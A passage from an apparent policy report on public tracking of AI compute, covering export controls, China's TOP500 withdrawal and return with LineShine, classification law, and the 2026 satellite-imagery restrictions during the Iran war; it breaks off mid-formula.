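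The Gulf war offers little support for either side of this argument. Iran threatened Stargate UAE over a dispute about power plants, not to stop a rush to superintelligence. The United States and Iran then agreed to a truce, but there is no evidence that the threat to the data center contributed. The episode does show that a visible, expensive site can give an enemy leverage in a dispute unrelated to AI.

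### What a map adds for each attacker

The table gives a rough judgement of how much a free and reliable map would add to what each kind of attacker could otherwise learn about a very large, publicly announced data center.

| Attacker | Address | Layout | Supply equipment | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with its own satellites | Nothing | Almost nothing | Little | Little |
| State or armed group that buys images | Little | Some | Some | Some |
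| Individual | Little | Some to much | Much | Some |

The address adds little in every row because owners, officials and newspapers have usually published it. It adds more for a small site, or for one whose developer has used a shell company and confidentiality agreements. Such a site is hard to find in satellite images without a lead, so even a state with its own satellites could learn something from a tracker that had already matched the building to its owner.

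An attacker who knows a data center's address can get images of its layout cheaply. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars a square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, images of the entire ten-square-mile Abu Dhabi campus would cost about $390. Free services offer older images, which may be good enough for a building that has stopped changing. The price would hardly deter an armed group that can afford drones, but it might deter a person acting alone.

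A tracker would help attackers most by identifying the equipment that supplies a site's power and cooling, because many people who could obtain a picture of the site couldn't interpret it. Epoch AI outlines and labels this equipment on its satellite images. Its written notes can also explain how a site gets its electricity and which parts look finished, as 404 Media found in the entry for Colossus 2. A military analyst wouldn't need this help, but an untrained person might, though that person would also lack other things needed for an attack.

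A site's function, meaning who uses it and for what, seems to have mattered more to Iran than its size, since Iran justified its attack in Bahrain by citing the building's supposed military role. Trackers can link a building to a user who doesn't advertise the connection, but users of the best-known sites tend to announce themselves, as OpenAI did in Abu Dhabi.

The labelled pictures are therefore the part of a public map that is hardest to justify on security grounds. They do help honest readers, who can count the cooling units and check the power estimate. But a tracker could instead publish the type and number of units without showing where they are. Readers could still repeat the calculation, and anyone who doubted the count could buy the image. Residents would still have the address, the owner and the expected demand for power and water.

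## How firms and states under export controls respond to exposure

Firms and governments under export controls may read a public tracker to find out how much outsiders know about them. Critics of tracking warn that smugglers who learn what gave a site away can hide the next one better, and that builders who fear new restrictions may stop publishing altogether. China's supercomputer centres offer the longest record of such behaviour, because a public ranking listed their machines for years before and after the United States restricted them.

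### The controls and the Entity List

Since October 2022, exporters have needed an American licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or many of the tools for making them. According to Pilz and colleagues, the US government tightened these rules in October 2023 and December 2024, then extended licensing to more countries through a new framework in early 2025, partly to reduce smuggling. The Trump administration dropped that framework in May 2025. In January 2026 it also moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but kept stronger chips off limits. The controls on chip-making tools were still in force in June 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* noted that ordinary processors (CPUs) faced much looser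 rules.

The government also restricts particular buyers. Exporters need a licence to send American goods and technology to the foreign organisations on its Entity List. A committee of officials can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). The bureau reviews licence applications for many listed organisations under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse them.

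### A ranking and a blacklist

The TOP500 supercomputer list gives each machine's location, processor and measured speed. A Chinese machine first topped the list in 2010. China's Tianhe-2 then led from 2013 to 2015 and its Sunway TaihuLight in 2016 and 2017, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

The first restrictions came while Tianhe-2 was still the world's fastest computer. In February 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added its builder, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. The bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) cites as the reason NUDT's use of American parts in Tianhe-2 and an older machine, both of which American officials believed were used for nuclear weapons work.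 Intel and Nvidia could no longer freely sell processors to the centres, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*.

In June 2019 the bureau added the supercomputer maker Sugon, three chip companies tied to it, and a military computing institute in Wuxi to the Entity List. It described Sugon, the institute and NUDT as the leaders of China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform at least 10^18 operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic. In April 2021 it added seven more entities: three chip designers and the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Zhengzhou and Wuxi, the home of TaihuLight (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List*, 2021).

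Many Chinese scientists linked the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers to the US Entity List. At a conference in Hamburg in June 2026, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide that matched Chinese machines on the TOP500 with institutions on the Entity List. In *ISC'26 recap*, an account of the conference, the supercomputing specialist Lockwood (2026) agreed that the United States had in effect turned the ranking into a "hitlist".

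The match doesn't show that American officials chose their targets from the TOP500. National centres run the biggest computers for state research, so they would appear near the top of any speed ranking and would also worry officials concerned about weapons research who had never opened the ranking. The bureau had other public evidence too. In its 2019 rule, it noted that Sugon had "publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses" for its computers. Sugon's disclosures about its customers seem to have hurt it more than a speed score could.

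### When the submissions stopped

Accounts of when China withdrew differ by up to seven years. Lockwood dates the withdrawal to 2016, insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) to 2017, and Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) to 2019. Pilz and colleagues give 2022, and The Next Web and The Standard give 2023.

The published TOP500 lists rule out the early dates for when China as a whole stopped submitting systems. China's lead in the number of ranked machines was still growing in November 2019, according to CDRinfo's *China Extends Lead in Number of TOP500 Supercomputers* (2019). In June 2022 China still had 173 ranked machines and the United States 126, according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. A year later the Chinese total was down to 134, and TechSpot counted one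 new Chinese machine. That November, ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) described China as no longer submitting domestic systems. By November 2024 China had 63 machines on the list and had added none in two consecutive lists, according to TOP500's *El Capitan achieves top spot, Frontier and Aurora follow behind*. Old machines drop off the bottom of the ranking as faster ones enter, so the falling total doesn't mean that China was switching computers off.

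China withdrew from the TOP500 supercomputer ranking in two stages. By 2021, it was withholding its leading machines. Trade press reports from that year describe two Chinese exascale computers that had run the ranking's test by March, but neither appeared on the list. Less prominent Chinese machines continued to enter until the first half of 2023. The last Chinese machine to rank first entered the list in 2016, and 2017 was China's last full year in first place.

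The two exascale machines had their results a month before the April 2021 listings, and the same trade press reports suggest that someone had decided early on to keep them quiet. If so, the April listings can't have caused that decision, though the 2019 listings, or fear of further ones, could have.

The later withdrawal of ordinary machines has another possible explanation. DIGITIMES notes that the decline coincided with the US blacklisting of Inspur, a major Chinese maker of such systems, in March 2023. A manufacturer that struggles to buy processors has fewer new machines to submit, even if it doesn't object to publicity.

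### Jack Dongarra's account of the motive

The best-known explanation for the missing machines comes from Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helped found the TOP500 and has kept in touch with Chinese colleagues. After a 2023 workshop in Beijing, he said that China might already have three exascale computers running, more than any other country. Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* reports his guess that China withheld results because holding first place might lead the United States to further restrict the flow of technology to China. A year later, he told the Wall Street Journal that the Chinese "have machines that are faster" but had not submitted results, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*.

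Dongarra knows many of the people involved, but he was speculating about the motive. His explanation is consistent with that of a Chinese scientist who anonymously told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that submissions had "halted indefinitely" and blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. China's science ministry did not respond to the newspaper, and no official Chinese explanation is well known.

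China still entered TaihuLight in the Top500 list in June 2016, sixteen months after the first US restrictions, and advertised that the machine used Chinese-designed processors. Fear of sanctions probably did not deter this disclosure because Washington had little left to withhold from that machine. Some later projects had more to lose. Phytium, one of the chip designers that Washington added to its Entity List in 2021, relied on a factory in Taiwan to make its chips. If this explanation is right, builders stop disclosing their machines when they still depend on suppliers that a foreign government can cut off.

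The silence was also incomplete. Chinese scientists still published research done on the hidden machines, and Dongarra said that specialists had a general idea of the machines' design from those papers. A Chinese computing society kept publishing a domestic ranking. It left out the exascale machines, but Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* found that 21 of its top 50 computers dated from 2021 to 2023. China mostly withheld the test result that would have made headlines abroad, so the public lost a simple, comparable figure for the computers' speed, though foreign experts still knew that they existed.

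### The return in June 2026

On 23 June 2026 the Chinese computer LineShine debuted in first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its measured speed as 2.198 exaflop/s, or 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic. That is 21.5% faster than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced. LineShine uses no GPUs. It runs on Chinese-designed LX2 processors, each with 304 cores, and draws about 42 MW.

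LineShine is in the Shenzhen centre that the United States put on the Entity List in April 2021. According to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), hardware development started in 2023, about two years after the listing. The centre had already lost its access to American processors, so it could not lose that access by publishing a result.

Observers at the time gave other reasons for the return. Addison Snell, who runs the research firm Intersect360, was not surprised that China had the fastest machine, but was surprised that it submitted the result and wanted "recognition for it". Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that China hoped to convince the world that export controls were useless, and was counting on people to ignore the details. Lockwood took a similar message from Lin's talk, that bans on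 American chips had failed to keep China from the top.

A more mundane explanation is that the designers had a way around the ban on submissions. Dongarra heard in China that they had built LineShine without government money and so felt free to enter it. Lockwood doubts this, since nobody at the conference named another sponsor. He also heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission. On either account, the decision would reflect the scientists' wishes at least as much as a government plan. Yutong Lu, the chief designer, told the conference that the machine was open to international collaboration, and Lockwood met a researcher from outside China who was already using it. Ambitious scientists, a proud government and a centre with nothing left to lose could all have favoured publication, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

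The designers disclosed the speed, the number of cores, the power draw and the layout of the network. They did not state who made the processor or by what manufacturing process, according to Dongarra's technical report. Lockwood noticed that they also avoided naming the exact type of memory, and thinks that some of the manufacturing or assembly may depend on foreign factories. An American official would need these missing details to find a supplier worth cutting off. Lockwood could still infer some of them. The published size and speed of the fast memory suggest an older standard that a Chinese manufacturer may have begun to ship in 2025.

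LineShine's designers published much like a company that reveals a total but withholds the breakdown. A government that reads such an announcement learns that its controls failed to prevent the machine from being built, but very little about why.

### Restrictions and rivalry after the announcement

Goodrich responded to the ranking by calling for stronger controls on the export and manufacture of CPUs for the Chinese market, and said the existing rules had a "loophole". According to Dongarra, fear of this kind of reaction had kept Chinese machines off the list. One analyst's proposal in a news story is far from a new rule, but it shows that the fear was reasonable. The machine had drawn attention to CPUs, which American controls had treated as much less important than GPUs.

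Lin also told the conference that losing first place in the ranking would bring more money to the US Department of Energy's supercomputers, and Lockwood expected the same. If Congress did vote for more money, it would be a rare documented case of a published figure leading a rival to build, though the figure would have come from the machine's owner, not an independent tracker.

The result is a poor guide to who leads in AI. LineShine came fourth on a test that includes the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI, reaching 7.92 exaflop/s against 16.7 for El Capitan, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Dongarra's report puts LineShine's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic at about 11 exaflop/s. Colossus had roughly 200 exaflop/s in March 2025, 18 times as much. Goodrich said that LineShine would not be among the top five if the large cloud companies submitted their machines.

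A legislator who read only the ranking could therefore vote for controls or subsidies aimed at the wrong problem.

### How much Chinese secrecy cost the trackers

Data on Chinese computing systems allow a rough test of whether outside researchers can still find systems when owners don't disclose them. Pilz and colleagues added fewer Chinese systems to their data for 2021 and 2022 than for earlier years, as one would expect if owners had become more secretive. A slump in construction is a less likely cause, because IDC's estimate of China's total computing speed grew about 3.5-fold between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022.

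The number of Chinese systems in the dataset rose again in 2024, and the dataset covered between 10% and 20% of IDC's total throughout. Even during the slump, the combined speed of the known Chinese systems grew about 3.3-fold, nearly as fast as IDC's total, because the researchers were finding fewer but bigger machines. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the extra secrecy had little effect on their coverage.

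This is good evidence that a determined tracker can keep up with national totals, unless Chinese owners hid machines from IDC too. The comparison ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover how owners responded to the more detailed maps that began appearing in late 2025.

The dataset's coverage looks much worse for the facts that matter to export controls. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies bought more than 200,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules at the time. The dataset includes about 2,000 of them. It includes none of the roughly one million H20s that Nvidia made for China, none of the roughly 230,000 Nvidia chips that the internet company Tencent reportedly acquired in 2024, and only 3% of those reported for ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

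Chinese announcements often give a system's speed without the type or number of its chips. Researchers can add such a system to a national total but can't tell whether it contains Huawei processors, Nvidia chips bought legally or smuggled ones. Pilz and colleagues suspect that some owners disclose little in order to avoid American scrutiny, even about chips they imported lawfully. Chinese secrecy may therefore have hidden little from the public about how much compute China has, but much more about where that compute came from.

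Before the 2022 export controls, a Chinese company that named its Nvidia chips was just advertising, but afterwards doing so could start an investigation. The controls probably changed what companies were willing to publish more than any tracker did, since a company with restricted chips would fear American officials even if no public database existed. A tracker adds to that fear by making obscure local announcements easier for officials to find.

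### Do evaders learn from being exposed?

The American government has long assumed that organisations under export controls respond to exposure. When the Bureau of Industry and Security added China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List in 2015, it skipped the usual public consultation. It explained that advance notice would have encouraged the organisations concerned to speed up their purchases, or to prepare new names and addresses before the rule took effect.

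Keeping the listing secret until it was announced did not stop China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) from getting around it. By June 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security had found that NUDT had since bought goods under another name and through four unlisted addresses, and it added the name and addresses to the entry. The government had to publish the original listing so that exporters would know to turn NUDT away, but NUDT also learned from it which name it could no longer use.

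The bureau's Entity List notices give a name and a short reason, but usually leave out how investigators traced particular purchases. NUDT could learn from the 2019 notice that investigators had discovered its second name, but not how. If a tracker publishes its evidence with its conclusions, an evader can learn both that it was discovered and how.

The bureau's 2019 listing of Sugon may also have moved business to a company not yet on the list. In August 2024 the New York Times reported that former Sugon executives had founded a new server company, Nettrix, about six months after the listing, and that it had become one of China's largest makers of AI servers. This does not prove evasion, since the founders may simply have seen customers whom Sugon could no longer supply. The bureau put Nettrix on the Entity List in March 2025. The article plausibly helped enforcement, though officials may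 already have been looking at Nettrix before it appeared.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. K. Shanmugam, a government minister, said the investigation started with an anonymous tip. That December, American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s, some exported and some intercepted. There is no public sign that a compute tracker prompted either case. Investigators of a shipment need invoices, customs declarations and witnesses, which overhead images of data centers don't provide.

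Public records can help investigators find where restricted chips might end up. In July 2025, Bloomberg used Chinese investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to report that firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centers in western China. The documents did not prove that anyone had obtained the chips, but they gave investigators places to look and quantities to ask about.

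Such records can disappear once foreigners start to cite them. Pilz and colleagues gave this risk as their reason for withholding their Chinese sources. Investigators can't tell from a missing page who removed it or why, so it is hard to count how often they have lost a source because of exposure. A local government that learns its tender documents have appeared in a foreign newspaper may also stop publishing tenders for any data center in the province.

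These cases support a narrower claim than the critics make. Organisations do adapt after a government names them, as NUDT did, but nobody has shown that a smuggler changed methods after reading a compute tracker. The lack of such a case is only weak evidence that trackers don't help smugglers, because a smuggler who adapted well would be hard to find. Still, investigators have caught smugglers years after journalists and officials described the trade in public.

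### Does exposure make cheating look common?

Publicity could also weaken export controls by leading others to believe that violations are common. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that revealing violations can weaken a rule, contrary to the common view that it always strengthens one. Some states follow a rule only as long as they expect most others to do so, and news of a violation can persuade them that cheating is widespread. Carnegie and Carson apply the argument to nuclear weapons. A government that discovers a secret weapons programme may prefer to deal with it quietly, because an announcement could lead the violator's neighbours to start their own.

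A state that learns its neighbour has a bomb may see a bomb of its own as the best protection. Chip smuggling differs because one trader's smuggling does not endanger other traders, and it may even reduce the profits from smuggling by bringing more chips to market. Chinese buyers also never agreed to the American rules, so news that other buyers ignore them does not break a shared understanding that everyone would comply.

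Publicity could still affect traders through their estimate of the risk. Suppose a trader would gain $1 million from an illegal shipment and lose $9 million if caught, and let p be the chance of being caught. Smuggling pays when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 9

or when p is below 10%. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. A trader who reads that figure, and can recall only a handful of prosecutions, might lower p from 15% to 5% and decide to take part. News of a conviction would push the estimate the other way. Exposure deters this trader only if punishment visibly follows.

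The original argument fits lawful sellers better. A server company that turns away a doubtful customer loses the sale, and its refusal achieves nothing if a less careful competitor ships the same machines. The company can accept that loss more easily if it believes its competitors are turning such customers away too. Repeated stories about successful smuggling could destroy that belief. Governments of countries that chips pass through face a similar problem, since checking re-exports is expensive and may drive trade to a neighbour that doesn't check.

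Allied governments may also doubt that the controls work. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China at some cost to their own manufacturers. If they concluded that China could obtain or build whatever it needed despite the controls, they would have less reason to accept that cost. Goodrich thought that China submitted LineShine for ranking to spread that belief. The ranking revealed no violation, but it could weaken support for the controls much as news of widespread cheating could.

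Keeping quiet about chip smuggling could also hurt enforcement, because legislators are unlikely to pay for more inspectors to fight a problem they have never heard of. Nobody has measured whether reports of smuggling have done more to discourage compliance or to strengthen enforcement. The effect probably depends on what a report contains. From an alarming total with no named cases, traders learn that many others got away with smuggling, and investigators get no leads. An entry that ties restricted chips to a particular company gives investigators a lead, although it also warns the company. A tracker that found such evidence could pass it to the authorities first and publish after they had acted, or after a fixed period if they did nothing.

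## When governments might classify compute data

A government that objected to a public tracker could try to classify the facts in it. In the United States, this would rarely work, because officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They can restrict the evidence that trackers rely on in other ways, and the most effective in 2026 was a request to satellite companies.

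### What American officials can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the proper authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must belong to one of eight categories. The official must also be able to describe how its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

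Three of the eight categories could cover compute data. One covers scientific, technological and economic matters related to national security, which could include a count of a rival's AI chips. Another covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of infrastructure, which could include a study of which substation failures would shut down a data center that the military uses. A third protects intelligence sources and methods, so it would cover a chip count from an informant.

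Most public tracking doesn't meet the ownership condition. When Epoch AI buys a picture of Colossus 2 and counts the chillers, no federal agency owns the estimate. An agency could reach the same figure with its own satellites and classify it, but Epoch AI could still publish its own estimate. The word "control" doesn't extend the order much further, because it means an agency's authority over access to information that the agency originated.

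The order's rule on compilations has the same limit. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone and that itself qualifies for classification. An Energy Department list of data centers, ranked by their importance to the armed forces, could be classified even if every address on it came from a newspaper. A private institute that made a similar list from the same newspapers would not violate the order.

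American courts have considered a similar case. Before the United States entered the Second World War, Edmund Heine gathered information about the American aircraft industry from magazines, technical catalogues and letters to manufacturers, and sent reports to Germany. A jury convicted him of espionage, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 1945 because anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have found the same facts. An institute that compiles public facts for the public would seem to have a stronger defence than Heine, who compiled them for a hostile power in wartime.

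The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, so they could not lawfully classify a chip count just to protect Google from its competitors.

### Laws that restrict the evidence

A government can also withhold documents that trackers use. Under a 2002 law, companies can voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and officials may not release those submissions under federal or state public-records laws. The protection applies to the submission, so a tracker that finds the same fact in a building permit can publish it. Under a similar rule, the federal energy regulator can withhold engineering details of the power grid, such as a substation's wiring diagram, but not information that only gives a facility's general location.

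The Freedom of Information Act, the main federal public-records law, exempts properly classified material, as Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* describes. It also exempts confidential business information. A 2019 Supreme Court decision made that second exemption easier to use, because companies no longer have to show that release would cause them substantial competitive harm. A company that told an agency how many chips it had could probably keep the number from becoming public.

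Air permits are harder to hide. The Clean Air Act lets companies protect trade secrets in their filings but requires emissions data to stay public, so Congress would probably have to change the law before regulators could withhold that data nationwide. States could still restrict blueprints and correspondence, as Kentucky already does with its exemption for site searches.

No well-known American law from 2025 or 2026 makes the location or size of private data centers secret, and many state legislators have been trying to limit nondisclosure agreements instead. The closest federal step was a June 2026 executive order that required several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyber operations. The government will produce those measurements itself, so it can classify them without claiming anything that a company or a tracker owns.

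### Information that is secret from the start

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the ownership condition. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing and making them is "Restricted Data" no matter who develops it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first.

The government tested this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine from publishing the article, one of very few times an American court has done so on security grounds. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same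 information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

No higher court decided whether the government can make a private citizen's own deductions secret. But the case shows that the government can win early in court and still fail to keep the information secret, because a second researcher with the same public sources can reach the same answer. Several trackers already estimate data center capacity, so an order against one would leave the others free to publish.

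The Atomic Energy Act wouldn't cover compute. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that LineShine displaced from the top of the TOP500, belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory and simulates warheads. The laboratory publishes the machine's speed, though it keeps the simulations secret. Congress would have to pass a new law to make compute figures born secret, and courts would probably examine it sceptically. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court held that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban on publication, even though the documents were classified and came from the government's own files.

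### China's broader rules

An American agency can apply its compilation rule only to its own information, but China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, has no comparable ownership condition. It covers national security and national interest matters in fields including the economy and science and technology, and the secrecy authorities can add others. The revised law also requires officials to guard against leaks from combining separate pieces of data, a provision they could plausibly apply to a private map of data centers.

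Two further rules make the boundary less certain. The 2024 revision requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. A 2023 revision extended the Counter-Espionage Law beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to national security or interests. Someone in China who wanted to compile a list of AI clusters for a foreign institute could not easily know whether doing so was legal, and might decide not to try.

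These powers haven't stopped Chinese organisations from publishing compute data when it suits them. Local governments advertise new computing zones, and LineShine's designers announced its speed. But Chinese officials can reverse such decisions much more freely than American ones can. American trackers will therefore probably keep documenting their own country better than China, which gives critics a reason to call public tracking one-sided.

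### How Planet Labs stopped publishing

American officials have more influence over satellite images than over the estimates that trackers make from them. Since 1992 every American company that operates imaging satellites has needed a federal licence. These licences let the government order a company to withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), on the restrictions in the Iran war, explains that such an order is hard to challenge under the First Amendment because it binds a satellite company rather than a news publisher. In 2020 the government narrowed the power and promised to limit any restriction to the smallest area and shortest time necessary.

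The government has never formally used shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the government instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 2026 there were far too many satellites for it to buy all their capacity.

Planet Labs, a Californian company, has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day. In the first days of the American and Israeli war against Iran, news organisations used its pictures to report damage that the Pentagon had not yet described. On 2 March CNN published an image of a command post in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. Other outlets used satellite images to show that the United States had probably carried out the strike that killed 175 people at an Iranian school.

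Planet normally releases images to customers almost immediately. On 6 March it said that it would hold back new pictures of the Gulf states for 96 hours, and called the delay "temporary" (AFP, 2026). Four days later it extended the delay to two weeks and widened the area to include all of Iran and nearby allied bases, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026). Planet said it wanted to prevent adversaries from using the images to target allied troops and civilians. Both Planet and its main American competitor, Vantor, said that no government had ordered these first restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

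On 4 April Planet told customers it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. It said the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do this voluntarily. Planet would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest, and expected the policy to last until the war ended (Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Vantor told Reuters the government had not contacted it, but it was already limiting who could order or buy images of places where American forces were operating.

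A voluntary request avoids the legal limits on shutter control, including the promise to keep restrictions small and short. Planet was also in a poor position to refuse. Defence and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of its business, up more than 50% in 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies provide as much as 59% of some satellite companies' revenue, according to a New York Times finding cited in Рудич (2026), *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*.

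### What reporters lost and what they found instead

The restrictions mainly slowed journalists down. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that outsiders most need independent images in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when governments are still giving conflicting accounts. He said the school strike, which happened before the restrictions began, might have remained a disputed claim without early images. Other reporters said they would have used Planet's images to pursue stories about weapons, troop positions and damage to American bases.

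Other suppliers filled part of the gap. News organisations bought images from the European company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each and used free ones from Copernicus, the European Union's observation programme. By May, European firms were also winning business from energy traders, insurers and shipping companies, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026).

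The Washington Post's most useful substitute came from Iranian media, which had published satellite images of the damage to American bases. The Post's reporters worked out where 128 of the images had been taken. They checked 109 against pictures from Sentinel-2, one of the Copernicus satellites, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). They counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. The restrictions delayed the story but did not prevent it, and they left American reporters relying partly on pictures chosen by Iran.

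The restrictions may not have protected American troops much. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American company. Iran had other suppliers, and on 8 May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for providing it with satellite images. According to The Space Review, Iran used commercial images, some of them bought by China, to direct missiles and drones at American bases. Planet may have denied Iran an extra source, but Iran could still get images of the bases from others.

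Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agreed that adversaries should not be able to use commercial pictures for targeting, but thought the two-week delay had already solved this problem. Lair guessed that the indefinite restriction had more to do with embarrassing revelations about the war. The agencies that CJR asked for an explanation declined to comment or did not respond.

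### Whether the restrictions have ended

In early July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had reopened its Middle East archive, which appeared to end the company's restrictions. But the United States resumed its attacks on Iran on 7 July. Two days later, Рудич wrote that restrictions still covered Iran and the surrounding region, and that there were similar blank areas in Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan, and at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

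In October the image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the areas it could not supply had shrunk considerably as tensions eased, though some remained. In November *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a New York Times video describing restrictions over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. On 2 December NEWSru.co.il reported in *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) that American companies were still limiting access. The limits outlasted the spring emergency by at least six months, though these accounts don't establish whether Planet reimposed its restrictions after July or never fully lifted them.

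They may also become more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate commercial satellite imaging, especially by companies that regularly supply the government. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the government's Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily sell pictures of the same places.

The restrictions covered the Gulf states, so they also affected anyone who wanted recent American satellite images of data centers there. A tracker could still have followed construction at Stargate UAE in free Sentinel-2 images, but could not have counted cooling units. Edwards shows that the blank areas can include places in the United States. If officials asked companies to withhold sharp images of large American data centers, trackers would lose their best evidence of power capacity but would still have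 permits, company filings and photographs from aircraft.

### Four situations that would make secrecy likelier

War gives governments the strongest reason to hide site data, as the attacks on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf suggest. The two-week delay that Lair thought sufficient for troops would protect a data center less, because it doesn't move. A delay could still hide changes, such as damage, repairs, new air defenses and temporary power supplies. A government could classify its own damage assessments and ask companies not to disclose theirs. Governments would have much less reason to hide a national chip total.

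A military programme to train AI models would bring different data under the classification order. If the Pentagon paid a company to train a model, the company would be producing information for the government, so officials could classify the amount of training compute, the schedule, site and results. The compute figure could be especially revealing because a rival could use it to estimate the model's abilities. Although a large campus would be visible to its neighbours, the government could hide which of its machines were used for military work.

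Estimates drawn from spies or secret satellites already qualify for classification under the order. They would mostly concern foreign compute stocks and sites, because American officials have easier ways to learn about domestic ones. A government can release such an estimate without the evidence behind it. Jeffrey Kessler did something like this in 2025 when he gave Congress a ceiling for Huawei's chip output. A national figure like that reveals little about its sources, unlike an exact chip count for a single building.

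Treaty inspections would produce the most detailed figures and probably the strictest secrecy. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreements forbid it to publish what its inspectors learn, though it may release summaries of nuclear material if its board decides to and the countries concerned agree. An AI treaty could keep chip serial numbers, building layouts and customers' names secret in the same way and still allow national totals to be published. American officials could easily classify such reports, because the executive order on classification presumes that releasing information a foreign government provided in confidence would damage national security.

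### What Georgy Flerov noticed

Secrecy can reveal what it is meant to hide. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei can split on their own. Early in 1942, Flerov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded, and found no response. American and British journals had almost stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and the leading researchers didn't seem to have moved on to other subjects.

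In 1940, American physicists agreed to hold back papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov concluded that they had stopped publishing on fission because they were working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. That September, the Soviet government ordered work on uranium to resume.

Flerov's deduction was right, but it probably wasn't decisive. Soviet spies had obtained British reports in 1941 on whether a bomb was feasible, so the government had better evidence than missing papers. The episode shows that a careful reader can detect a secret programme from a change in what people publish. Secrecy may still have been the right choice, since German scientists might have learned much more from the withheld papers than Flerov learned from their absence.

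What a rival would learn from a sudden silence about compute depends on how often silence has an ordinary cause. Let p be the chance that the rival gives to a secret programme beforehand, a the chance of silence if there is one, and b the chance of silence if there isn't. After the silence, the rival should put the chance of a programme at

pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

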